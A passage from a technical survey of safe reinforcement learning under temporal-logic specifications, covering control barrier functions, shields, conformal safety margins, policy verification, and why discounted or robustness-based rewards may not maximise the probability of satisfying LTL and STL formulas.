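With p₁ = p₂ = 1, a robot two metres away at 1.5 metres per second must brake at 1 m/s² or more. If it can brake at no more than 0.6 m/s², no action satisfies the condition, even though the robot could stop within 1.9 metres. Raising p₂ to 2 initially reduces the required braking to 0.5 m/s². But even under full braking, ψ falls to zero about 1.06 metres from D, where the condition requires braking at 1.06 m/s² whatever the value of p₂.

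STL tasks need barriers that change over time. *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2020) uses such barriers to coordinate several robots. Each barrier is the formula's predicate plus a decreasing function γ(t). Suppose a robot starts five metres from the centre of B, so that μ_B = −4, and must arrive within 30 seconds. With γ(t) = 4.5 − 0.16t, the condition μ_B + γ(t) ≥ 0 confines the robot to a disc around B whose radius is 5.5 metres at the start, 3.1 metres after 15 seconds and 0.7 metres at the deadline. A robot that never leaves this shrinking disc therefore reaches B in time. For an "always" that begins later, γ falls just below zero before the interval starts.

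Liu and colleagues' construction excludes "or", "until" and nested temporal operators, so the delivery task would have to become "A in the first 30 seconds and B between seconds 30 and 60". A delivery at second 25 would then not count. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) removes these restrictions by building the barriers from spatiotemporal tubes, the moving regions that Jagabathula and colleagues used for rewards.

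### Training through the barrier

If an engineer adds the barrier after training, the network does not learn how the filter will change its actions. BarrierNet makes the quadratic program the network's last layer. Gradients can pass through the program's solution, so training adjusts the barriers and the proposed actions together.

The December 2025 version by Liu and colleagues uses three networks. The first sets the shape of each γ from the robot's starting state, the second proposes actions, and the third adjusts the p values during the run. Training uses a known model of the robot and maximises a smoothed robustness score. The score also includes the motor limits and the margin by which ψ stays above zero, because a positive ψ makes it easier to find an allowed action.

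In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to reach one region within 2 seconds and another between seconds 2 and 5, while avoiding two obstacles. Over 500 training iterations, average robustness peaked at about 0.45 with constant p values, 0.6 with varying ones, and 0.7 when the score also included the feasibility margin. An ordinary network without the barrier layer scored lower at nearly every iteration. With untrained barriers set at random, robustness was negative and the robot missed the second region.

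Liu and colleagues also plotted ten runs of each controller. All the runs with varying p values satisfied the formula, but several with constant values went through an obstacle, even though those controllers also had a barrier layer. The method's theorem assumes that the quadratic program always has a solution and that the condition holds in continuous time. The simulated controller updated its action only ten times a second, and a plan that is safe at every update can break a constraint between updates, as Yang, Tron and Belta (2019) showed in *Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Control Barrier Function*. After initialisation, Liu and colleagues stopped enforcing the motor limits as hard constraints and relied on the training score instead. Without the feasibility margin, the controller broke these limits at some iterations.

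Kim and colleagues write the rules in a version of LTL that includes real-valued inequalities. Before the robot runs, a solver checks that for every possible observation and every state of the shield's memory, some action satisfies the rules. If the check fails, the designer has to change the system. At run time, the shield picks the safe action closest to the network's proposal. The check may never finish for the full logic, so they allow only rules whose next values follow from the current state and action, and they assume deterministic dynamics. They report that the shield kept their robot safe without lowering its success rate.

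The proof only covers the rules as written. In one simplified example, Kim and colleagues want to keep an agent on a line from going below zero, so they forbid steps below −1 whenever its position x is less than 1. An agent at 0.5 can still take a step of −0.8, which obeys the rule but puts it at −0.3.

### Turning past errors into a safety margin

A filter depends on accurate predictions, and conformal prediction measures how far off they tend to be. The engineer runs the robot many times, records the gap between each predicted and actual value, and finds a number q such that, say, 90% of the gaps are no larger than q. If later errors come from the same distribution, the true value lies within q of the prediction about 90% of the time, whatever the shape of that distribution. Suppose a monitor predicts that the delivery robot will stay 0.4 metres clear of D. If q is 0.25 metres, an error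 of that size would still leave 0.15 metres of clearance, so the robot may go on. If q is 0.5 metres, the error could exceed the predicted clearance, so the monitor intervenes.

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, tried this on a simulated F-16 fighter in which only airspeed and engine power changed. A PPO-trained policy set the throttle. The formula required the airspeed to stay within a band around its target for the last few seconds of a one-minute run. A linear model predicted the airspeed over the next six steps, or 0.6 seconds, and the shield looked for a throttle setting with positive worst-case robustness. If there was none, it took the setting with the highest worst-case robustness.

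They compared this shield with the policy alone and with what they call a rule-based STL shield, which only limits how fast the throttle can change. The strongest stress test changed the aerodynamic model, capped the throttle, added noise and delay, and moved the target mid-run. It also narrowed the band from 5% to 2%. The table shows how often each controller satisfied the formula in 20 runs.

| Conditions | Policy alone | Throttle-rate limit | Conformal shield |
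|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild stress | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate stress | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong stress | 60% | 75% | 95% |

Under strong stress, the conformal shield succeeded in 19 runs and the policy alone in 12, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The two shields differed by only four runs, which could be due to chance.

The 95% figure is an experimental result, not a guarantee. Beirami and Islam chose q to cover only 70% of errors and calibrated it on undisturbed runs, so the errors under stress came from a different distribution. A larger q can allow for a limited shift in distribution, but this step is optional in their procedure.

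The shield also made the aircraft slower to respond. When the target fell from 500 to 450 feet per second in normal conditions, the policy alone settled in 2.3 seconds. It took 4.7 seconds with the rate limit and 6.3 seconds with the conformal shield, although all three satisfied the formula.

Training with the shield in place can reduce such drawbacks. If the shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions, the policy learns in an environment without the unsafe ones. If the shield overrides actions instead, the designer has to decide what reward a rejected action gets. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either a penalty or the reward that the replacement action earned. With either choice, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

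### Checking the policy after training

A proof that the trained policy satisfies the formula without the filter would make the filter unnecessary. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish such verification from falsification, which searches for a run that violates the formula. Falsification is effective at finding bugs, but failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists.

Reachability analysis follows a set of states at once. A program starts with a box of possible initial states, bounds the actions the network could take anywhere in it, and computes a new box that contains every possible next state. If none of the first 300 boxes touches D, no run from the initial box enters D within 300 steps. This requires the equations of motion and a bound on any disturbance. The boxes also include states the robot can't reach, and this excess builds up. A 20-centimetre box that grows by 5%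 per step is 2.3 metres wide after 50 steps. It may then overlap D even though no real run comes close, in which case the analysis can't determine whether a run could enter D. Larger networks and more state variables make tight boxes harder to compute.

A certificate can cover runs of any length. A barrier certificate is a function that is zero or positive at every starting state, is negative throughout D, and never becomes negative while the policy is in control. If such a function exists, the robot never enters D. A control barrier function only requires that some safe action exists, whereas a certificate must work for the action the network takes. Researchers can train a second network to serve as the certificate, but they must then check the conditions at every state, not just at samples. Haesaert and Soudjani (2018), in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic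 Systems*, add that a certificate may not exist and that the method covers only some temporal formulas.

Their own method replaces the continuous system with a finite one and keeps account of the error. Two numbers describe the match between the systems. Their outputs differ by at most ε, and at each step the match may fail with probability at most δ. The program forms the product of the finite system and the formula's automaton, and computes a value V for each state:

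V(x, q) = max(0, E[V(x′, q′)] − δ)

Here E is the average over possible next states, and V is 1 once the automaton accepts. The program assumes the worst label among all points within distance ε. The result is a lower bound on the probability that the original system satisfies the formula. The bound applies to guarantee formulas, such as "collect the package, then deliver it, and avoid obstacles until then".

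Haesaert and Soudjani tested that task on a robot in a 20-by-20 square, with random disturbances and moves of up to one unit per step in each direction. They used 49 possible actions and obtained ε = 0.6 and δ = 0. The robot completed the delivery in every simulated run they show. In another example, they reduced a three-variable model to one variable, which gave δ = 0.03. Each step then subtracts three percentage points from the guaranteed probability, so the guarantee for a 20-step task can't exceed 40%.

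The method builds its own controller, and Haesaert and Soudjani work out the details only for linear systems. To apply it to a trained network, an engineer would have to bound the network's actions over every cell, as in reachability analysis. Grid size also limits the method, since 24 cells per axis make 576 cells in two dimensions and about 190 million in six. For a policy that takes camera images, the engineer would also need a model of the image the camera produces in each state.

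## Does the policy with the highest reward satisfy the formula most often?

For tasks that never end, the policy with the highest return is not always the one most likely to satisfy the formula, even when the reward is built from the formula's automaton and training works perfectly.

Take the patrol formula G F A, which requires the robot to keep returning to A forever. Its automaton is in the accepting state whenever the robot is in A, so the obvious reward is 1 for each step there. Suppose the robot can choose between two routes:

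- A steep ramp leads straight into A. With probability 0.6 the robot gets up it and stays in A forever. Otherwise it falls into a ditch and never gets out.
- A level loop passes through A on every tenth step, and the robot can follow it forever without risk.

The loop satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the ramp with probability 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards counted from arrival in A, the ramp earns 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 6 on average. The loop earns 1 + 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9²⁰ + …, or about 1.54. A perfect learner would therefore choose the ramp.

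A discount factor closer to one doesn't help. At 0.99 the ramp's return is 60 and the loop's is about 10.5, and the ratio approaches six to one as the factor approaches one. The return depends on how often the robot is in A, but the formula only requires that the visits never stop.

### Making every success worth the same

Sadigh and colleagues published an early reward for LTL in 2014, based on a Rabin automaton. This kind of automaton has pairs of sets, one of good states and one of bad states, and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits good states infinitely often and bad states only finitely often. The reward is a positive constant in good states and a negative constant in bad states. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, credit Hahn and colleagues with showing in 2019 that this reward is incorrect.

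The ramp and the loop show one way it can fail, because G F A needs no bad states, so the reward is the same as the one above. Bad states add another problem. Suppose the robot can reach A only by crossing D once, and the formula allows any finite number of visits to D. If each step in D gives a reward of −10 and the discount factor is 0.9, a robot that crosses D and then stays in A forever earns −10 + 9 = −1, which is less than the 0 earned by a robot that never moves and so violates the formula.

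Hahn and colleagues' own method replaces the running total with a single event, as Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. The program adds an artificial end state to the product of environment and automaton. Whenever the robot is in an accepting state, its next move leads to the end state with probability 1 − λ. The program can make this random choice without knowing any of the environment's transition probabilities. The policy maximises the probability of ever reaching the end state.

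With λ = 0.9, a robot on the loop keeps visiting A until the coin sends it to the end state, so it reaches that state with probability 1. A robot that takes the ramp reaches it with probability 0.6. How often the robot visits A no longer affects these probabilities.

Choosing λ is difficult. Suppose the loop is closed and the alternative to the ramp is a dock inside A, where the robot has a one in 1,000 chance per step of rolling into the ditch. On an endless run it will almost surely roll in, so the dock satisfies the formula with probability 0. But with λ = 0.99, the dock leads to the end state with probability 0.91, because the coin usually comes up before the robot rolls away. The policy would choose the dock over the ramp. Raising λ to 0.9999 cuts the dock's score to 0.09, but if the chance of rolling away were one in a million, the score would be 0.99 and the choice would be wrong again.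 For every finite environment, some λ is high enough, but as Alur and colleagues point out, that value depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. In practice, people pick a large default. A larger λ also delays the signal, since at 0.9999 the robot visits A 10,000 times on average before it reaches the end state.

A scheme that Bozkurt and others proposed in 2020 stays closer to ordinary reinforcement learning and uses two discount factors. The robot earns 1 − γ_B in an accepting state and nothing elsewhere. The program discounts later rewards by γ_B after an accepting state and by γ after any other state, where γ is the larger factor. The ramp then earns 0.6 × (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B) = 0.6, exactly its satisfaction probability. A loop of n steps earns

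(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γⁿ⁻¹)

which is close to 1 only if γ is close enough to one. These are the returns with γ_B = 0.9:

| γ | Ramp | Ten-step loop | Hundred-step loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 0.9999 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0.99 the ramp still has a higher return than both loops, and at 0.999 it has a higher return than the longer one. The dock also requires γ_B to be close to one, for the same reason that it requires λ to be. But raising γ_B to 0.999 while γ stays at 0.9999 cuts the return of the ten-step loop from 0.99 to 0.53. Both factors therefore have to approach one, with γ much closer to it than γ_B, and how close they must be again depends on the environment.

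Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest a similar rule, which discounts only where the robot earns a reward. Their equivalence theorem, described under the first view, holds for some discount factor close enough to 1. This is consistent with the objection by Alur and colleagues that nobody can compute that factor without knowing the environment.

### A discount factor of exactly one

The last row of the table is a reason to set γ to 1, and several research groups have done so. This causes a problem for the learning algorithm, which can't add up the rewards of an infinite run. Instead, it keeps an estimate V(s) of the future return from each state s and adjusts these estimates until they satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state.

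Xuan and colleagues give an example with three states. From the first, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state, and the robot can't leave either. We can think of these as A and the ditch. The equations are

V(A) = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B V(A)

V(ditch) = γ V(ditch)

The first equation has one solution, V(A) = 1. If γ is below one, the second also has one solution, V(ditch) = 0. But if γ = 1, every number solves the second equation. If the learner then starts with V(ditch) = 2, no later experience corrects the error, and the resulting policy steers into the ditch. If γ is slightly below one, updates correct the error slowly. At γ = 0.999, the estimate is still about 0.74 after 1,000 updates.

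Xuan and colleagues prove that with γ = 1 the true values are the equation's only solution if the values are zero in every trap. A trap is a set of states that contains no accepting state and that the robot can't leave under its policy. Finding the traps in advance would require knowing which transitions are possible. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (Xuan and Wang, 2024) shows that starting every estimate at zero is enough when the policy is fixed and the updates use the true transition probabilities. The estimates in the traps then stay at zero, and the others converge to the true values.

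The guaranteed rate of convergence can be very low. With γ_B = 0.9, five non-accepting states outside the traps and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the error bound shrinks by only one part in a million every six updates, so halving it takes about four million updates. Real convergence may be much faster. Convergence is harder to guarantee for a neural network, because its estimates don't usually start at exactly zero and training on one state also changes the estimates for others. Even when the estimates are stored in a table, letting them start at any finite values, as Hasanbeig and colleagues do, is unsafe if the discount factor is 1 in a trap.

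### Why no discounted reward works everywhere

Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward can avoid these thresholds, even for a formula as simple as "eventually B". For any reward machine and discount factor that a designer fixes in advance, there are transition probabilities under which the policy with the highest return is not the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

For example, suppose a robot can reach B either by jumping a gap, which succeeds in one step with probability 0.95 and otherwise destroys the robot, or by waiting at a gate that opens with probability 0.001 on each step. Waiting always succeeds eventually. But with a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, the expected return is 0.94 for jumping and 0.09 for waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99999, the expected return for waiting rises to 0.99, but if the gate opens only once in ten million steps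 on average, it drops to about 0.01.

The proof extends this to every discounted reward. It starts with an environment where the gate never opens and the jump always works. Jumping must earn more than waiting there, by some margin, or the reward would already favor the wrong policy. Because of discounting, everything after some step t is worth less than half that margin. The proof then changes the environment so that the gate can open, but so rarely that it is almost certainly still closed at step t, and the jump fails with a tiny probability. The returns barely change, so jumping still earns more, but waiting is now more likely to succeed. The proof doesn't depend on the number of states in the reward machine, so it also applies to rewards that depend on the whole history. Alur and colleagues add that a similar proof works for safety formulas.

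This theorem assumes that the environment is left unchanged, so it does not cover devices such as Hahn's coin. A second theorem covers these too, provided the program takes a bounded number of real steps for each simulated one. It applies to robust translations, in which any policy close enough to the best for the reward is also close to the best for the formula. Robustness matters because learning usually finds only nearly optimal policies.

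Suppose a robot must never fall, and can either hold its position or leap. In the real environment, holding never fails and leaping always does. A slightly wrong estimate gives holding a probability δ of slipping on each step and leaping a probability δ of landing safely. Under this estimate, a robot that holds forever will almost surely slip, so leaping is better. However small δ is, the policy that leaps has a satisfaction probability of 0 in the real environment, while the best policy has 1. Discounted returns, by contrast, change only slightly when the transition probabilities do. Alur and colleagues prove that no robust translation can turn objectives like "never fall" into discounted returns.

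### Why more training data does not settle it

A learning algorithm could also directly optimize the probability of satisfying the formula instead of discounted rewards. It would then need some guarantee that its policy is good after a finite amount of experience. The standard guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. In every environment, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

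Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. Their example uses two environments in which a robot starts in state g, must eventually reach state h, and has two actions. Either action leaves it in g with probability 1 − p. In the first environment, action 1 leads to h with probability p, and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. The second environment swaps the two actions.

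The best policy always picks the right action and succeeds with probability 1. But until the robot has seen itself leave g, the environments look identical and it can only guess. The probability that it sees a departure within N samples is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.000001 and 10,000 samples, this is about 1%. The learner doesn't know p, so it can never tell whether N was large enough. For a tolerance below one half, the formula gives a lower bound on the samples it needs:

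N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For a failure probability of 10%, the bound is about 1,600 samples when p is 0.001 and 1.6 million when p is 0.000001, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. It holds even for a learner that can test any action in any state without first reaching that state.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas as a class. Yang and colleagues' result is stronger because it shows that no PAC algorithm exists for even a single non-finitary formula. They show that every such formula has an "uncommittable" trace, which ends in a pattern that repeats forever. After any number of repetitions, a suitable change could still reverse the verdict. In the delivery task, a robot violates the formula if it wanders on open floor forever, but at any time it could still visit A and then B. An environment that repeats the pattern while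 the robot waits, and then branches with probability p, recreates the example with g and h.

Finitary formulas do have a PAC guarantee. Their automaton accepts or rejects within H steps, so a reward of 1 for acceptance needs no discount, and existing PAC algorithms handle undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps. This covers the sampled version of the delivery task with deadlines. The guarantee can require a very large number of samples, which grows with the size of the automaton and at least with the cube of H, so doubling H multiplies it by eight or more.

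Yang and colleagues also tested 15 algorithms, pairing each of five reward schemes with each of three standard learning methods. In the example with g and h, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and measured how often each algorithm learned a policy within 0.1 of the best. For each p, this share rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but the rise took more samples when p was smaller. They found the same pattern in a grid world where the robot often got stuck in its cell.

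These results confirm that existing algorithms depend on a probability that the user doesn't know, and show that the algorithms work when p isn't too small. But both tasks only required the robot to reach a goal, so they couldn't reveal the failure on the ramp and the loop. Sadigh's scheme, one of the five, can do well here because a robot that has reached h satisfies the formula permanently and collects a reward on every later step.

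### Average reward

Averaging the reward over time, instead of discounting it, gives late rewards the same weight as early ones. For "eventually B", Alur and colleagues use a machine that gives a reward of 1 on every step after the robot first reaches B. A successful run then averages 1 however long it takes to reach B, so waiting at the gate scores 1 and jumping scores 0.95. A similar machine works for safety formulas.

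Patrols are harder to reward correctly. A reward of 1 per step in A would give the ramp an average of 0.6 and the loop only 0.1. Alur and colleagues prove that no machine that reads only labels can fix this for G F A. Such a machine must give a higher average to a run that is always in A than to one that is never there. A robot that keeps returning to A, but rarely enough, satisfies the formula with an average close to that of a run that is never in A. A route that stays in A with a probability slightly below 1 would then score higher.

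They left open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can. Such a machine still needs memory. For example, a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once drives around elsewhere forever after the visit, just like a car that never goes. A machine that doesn't record the visit gives both cars the same average reward.

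The machine in the paper stores the automaton's state and every transition seen so far. From these it computes which cycles satisfy the formula, and selects one action for each state on them. The robot earns a reward of 1 on every step while it follows these actions. The reward stops if the robot deviates, and resumes only if it discovers a new transition, which may change the set of cycles. On the level loop, the robot earns a reward on all ten steps of each lap, so the loop averages 1 and the ramp 0.6. Any policy's average reward is at most its probability of satisfying the formula, and the highest achievable values of the two are equal. A policy that is nearly optimal for the reward is therefore nearly optimal for the formula. This is consistent with the theorem on robust translations because average reward itself can jump when the transition probabilities change slightly.

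To learn from this reward, the algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. In round k it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so the algorithm almost surely fails in only finitely many rounds. The paper proves that from some round onwards all its policies are optimal.

The user gets no finite-time guarantee, because they cannot tell from the data when that round has come. The machine can also be enormous. An environment with ten states and two actions has 200 conceivable transitions, and the machine needs a different memory state for each set of them. That makes about 10⁶⁰ memory states, before counting the automaton's states. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, a machine the size of the automaton is enough. The theorems also assume that the environment has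 finitely many states and that the robot can always observe the current one.

### Replacing the formula with something learnable

Another response is to choose an objective for which a guarantee exists. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives uniform continuity as a sufficient condition. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted reward has this property. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 917 adds less than 0.01. "Eventually A" does not have it, because two runs can agree for any number of steps and still score 0 and 1.

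The proof cuts each run off at step H and replaces the rest with an arbitrary fixed ending, which turns the objective into a finite task. If a program can also compute the score to any precision, it can find H itself, and the guarantee then covers computing time as well as samples. The condition holds for reward machines, and for the scheme with two discount factors when both are fixed below one.

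This guarantee applies to the substitute objective, so it doesn't ensure that the learned policy satisfies the formula most often. With γ_B = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, a PAC algorithm would reliably learn to take the ramp, because the ramp earns more reward under those discount factors. Moving the factors closer to one makes the substitute more faithful to the formula, but it also lengthens H and so increases the number of samples needed.

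Discounted logics change the meaning of the formula itself. In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each operator expires after a random number of steps. For example, F₀.₁ B requires the robot to reach B before the operator expires, which has a 10% chance of happening on each step. A robot that needs 20 steps succeeds about one time in eight. Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that this logic is PAC-learnable too.

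Unlike LTL, geometric LTL is sensitive to delay. A user who writes F₀.₁ B is asking for a discounted reward on arrival, so the robot would jump the gap instead of waiting at the gate. That may be what the user wants, since a wait of ten million steps for a parcel is rarely acceptable. But the user has to choose the expiry rate and accept its tradeoff between speed and reliability. A fixed deadline is easier to understand and makes the formula finitary, but it doesn't constrain what happens afterwards.

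### Assuming more about the environment

The impossibility proofs depend on events that can be arbitrarily rare. If an engineer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, the learner can calculate how long to wait before ruling a transition out. Brázdil and colleagues gave an algorithm with a PAC guarantee under this assumption in 2014. Fu and Topcu gave one the same year for a learner that is given the set of possible transitions and the time the environment takes to settle into a steady state. These methods keep the original formula, but each guarantee fails if its assumption is wrong. The minimum-probability assumption is also hard to apply to a robot with real-valued positions, because the probability of landing on any exact point is usually zero.

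An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues assumes less but gives a weaker guarantee. It runs for a set time and returns a policy, along with a bound on how far that policy may be from the best. The bound can be 1, which makes it uninformative.

The theorems are a poor guide to how often neural policies go wrong in practice. Their counterexamples are worst cases, and Alur and colleagues accept that existing algorithms work well in experiments, even with continuous states. They suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning easier. The positive theorems also don't guarantee that a neural network will find the best policy, even when the reward is right. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that convergence guarantees for neural networks are "not well developed".

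If the task has a deadline, an engineer can test the trained policy without using the reward. A thousand independent runs are enough to estimate its probability of satisfying the formula to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence. For an endless patrol, no finite set of runs can give such an estimate without further assumptions, because every run stops before the formula can be judged true or false.

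## Does a higher robustness score make satisfaction more likely?

A deadline avoids the problems of endless runs because every run then ends with a definite verdict. But rewarding robustness instead of the verdict creates a different problem, because training maximises the average score over many runs, and a policy can raise that average by succeeding with wider margins as well as by succeeding more often.

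Suppose two policies have learned the delivery task with deadlines, where A and B are discs with a radius of one metre:

- The cautious policy cuts 10 centimetres into each zone. Every run satisfies the formula, with a robustness of 0.1.
- The bold policy drives through the centre of each zone and keeps at least a metre away from D. In 80% of runs it satisfies the formula with a robustness of 1. In the other 20% it runs out of time half a metre short of B and scores −0.5.

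The bold policy's expected robustness is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7, compared with 0.1 for the cautious one. Training on robustness therefore favours the bold policy, even though it fails one run in five. With the same margins, its expected robustness would still be higher if it succeeded only 41% of the time. For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues made satisfaction probability the main objective of their reward machines for STL.

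Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, split expected robustness into its parts:

E[ρ] = P·m₊ + (1 − P)·m₋

Here P is the satisfaction probability, m₊ is the average score of the runs that satisfy the formula, and m₋ is the average score of those that violate it. In a model of a chemical reaction, P and E[ρ] usually rose together, with a correlation of 0.84 when a threshold in the formula was varied and 0.97 when a reaction rate was varied. This relationship is less certain to hold in training, because training searches for the policy with the highest score and may find one with a high E[ρ] but a low P.

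The bold policy is sometimes the better choice. If the real robot's position can differ from the simulated one by 20 centimetres, the cautious policy may fail on every delivery, while the bold one still succeeds 80% of the time.

### When the two objectives agree

In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) treated maximising the probability of satisfaction, P, and maximising the expected robustness, E[ρ], as separate problems.

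They argue that the solutions coincide for formulas of the form "eventually ψ, before a deadline". As in the history method of Aksaray and colleagues, a state is the sequence of grid cells that the robot has recently visited. They make three assumptions:

- Each state settles whether ψ is true.
- Robustness has a lower and an upper limit.
- A state closer to satisfying ψ, or deeper inside the satisfying set, is at least as likely to exceed any given robustness.

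These assumptions are too weak. Suppose a robot has two moves left to enter B. Moving right always takes it to a cell at the edge of B, which scores 0.1, and it can't reach the centre from there with its last move. Moving up takes it to a different edge cell with probability 0.8, and from there its last move reaches the centre, which scores 1. Otherwise, the robot slips back to a cell from which it can't reach B in time, and its best score stays at −0.5. All three assumptions hold, yet moving up has the higher expected robustness and the lower satisfaction probability.

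The proof is wrong because it varies P while holding the average margins, m₊ and m₋, fixed. If these margins were the same for every policy, the result would follow from the equation above, because E[ρ] would rise with P. But in most tasks, the policy affects the margins as well as P.

### Why training on robustness won the experiments

Jones and colleagues trained a policy for each objective on two navigation tasks, and Aksaray and colleagues did the same in 2016 with rewards at every step. All four tasks took place on small grids, and both groups used tables of values instead of neural networks.

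| Task | Satisfied: trained for probability | Satisfied: trained for robustness | Mean robustness: trained for probability | Mean robustness: trained for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, reach a region, then stay away | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 2015, keep visiting two regions | 0% | 100% | −0.64 | 0.11 |
| 2016, reach a region | 99.9% | 100% | 0.52 | 1.50 |
| 2016, keep visiting two regions | 73.2% | 93.6% | 0.08 | 0.42 |

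The policies trained for probability in the second and fourth rows had not reached their optimum, since no policy can have a higher satisfaction probability than the one that maximises it. Jones and colleagues attribute the gap to the "partial credit" a robot gets under robustness for almost keeping up the required cycle. The experiments are good evidence that robustness is easier to learn from, but they don't show that the policy that maximises robustness is also the most likely to satisfy the specification.

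The 2016 rewards were also only proxies for the two objectives. At each step, the robustness version gives a reward of e^(50ρ) for "eventually" and −e^(−50ρ) for "always". Aksaray and colleagues justify this by assuming that the policy with the highest average of a quantity also has the highest average of its logarithm. This assumption holds when every run of a policy is the same, but not when outcomes are random, so their bound on the loss fails in general.

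On an "eventually" task, the exponential reward can strongly favor a policy that almost always fails. The cautious policy receives e⁵, or about 148, for a step with robustness 0.1, while a policy that scores 1 once in a million runs and −0.5 otherwise receives about 5 × 10¹⁵ on average. On an "always" task, the exponential instead penalizes violations heavily. The cautious policy's penalty for a step at 0.1 is 0.007, while the bold policy's occasional scores of −0.5 bring its average penalty to 14 billion. The 2016 task with the large gap was an "always" task, so its reward penalized failure much more heavily than expected robustness would have.

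Jones and colleagues also defend maximising robustness when no policy can satisfy the formula. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of zero, so maximising that probability may return any policy. Maximising robustness returns the policy that comes closest to satisfying the formula on average. If the delivery robot is too slow to reach B in time, it still ends up near B.

But the failing run with the highest score may not be the one the user would choose. Suppose the robot can either stay well clear of D and stop 0.5 metres short of B, or cut 0.4 metres into D and stop 0.4 metres short of B. The second run has the higher score, −0.4 against −0.5, so a robot that maximises the score enters D even though it could have avoided it.

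### A lower bound on satisfaction probability

A high enough expected score does guarantee some satisfaction. In November 2026, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner proved a bound for their behavior-tree reward. Let U be the final robustness of a run minus any penalties for time spent in forbidden zones (their version also allows for scaling and discounting). A run that violates the specification has U ≤ 0. A run that satisfies it has U ≤ U*, where U* is the highest score of any possible run and must be positive. Therefore

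E[U] ≤ P·U* + (1 − P)·0

and dividing by U* gives

P ≥ E[U] / U*

In the delivery example, U* is 1, the score at the centre of a zone. Neither policy enters D, so there are no penalties. The bound guarantees that the bold policy succeeds at least 70% of the time, which is close to its true rate of 80%. For the cautious policy, it guarantees only 10%, although that policy always succeeds.

The bound is exact only if every success scores U*, the best possible score, and every failure scores 0. To guarantee a satisfaction probability of 95%, the average score must be at least 95% of U*, and a negative average gives no guarantee. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge that the bound is loose in random environments, where a policy with large margins and occasional failures can outscore one that always succeeds narrowly.

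In a deterministic environment, each sequence of actions from a given start produces exactly one run, so an action that leads to the centre of B once leads there every time. If any run from that start has a positive score, the policy with the highest return produces the run with the highest score. That score is also positive, so the run satisfies the formula. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove this for a finite set of actions, provided that almost every start allows a positive score.

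The result applies only to a policy that is optimal from every start. A neural network seldom is, and its average score drops only slightly if it fails from starts where the best possible score is low. For example, if the best possible score is 1 from half the starts and 0.1 from the other half, a network that scores 1 on every run from the first half and 0 on every run from the second averages 0.5 instead of 0.55, but fails half its runs.

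### Metres, degrees and radians

A change of units can reverse the ranking of policies when the specification has several predicates, though not when it has only one, because then every score is multiplied by the same number. Suppose the delivery robot must also face a shelf to within 10 degrees when it reaches B, and all its other margins are larger than those given here. A new cautious policy always arrives with margins of 0.3 metres and 2 degrees. A new bold policy always has a distance margin of 0.5 metres. Its heading margin is 8 degrees in 80% of runs, but in the other 20% it misses the heading limit by 6 degrees.

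| Measure of heading | Cautious policy: expected robustness | Bold policy: expected robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Radians | 0.035 | 0.091 |
| Both margins as a share of their maximum | 0.2 | 0.28 |

Measuring angles in radians instead of degrees changes which policy gets the higher robustness score, even though the robots behave identically. In degrees, a failure lowers the score by 6 points and the cautious policy scores higher, but in radians the same failure lowers it by only about 0.1 and the bold policy scores higher.

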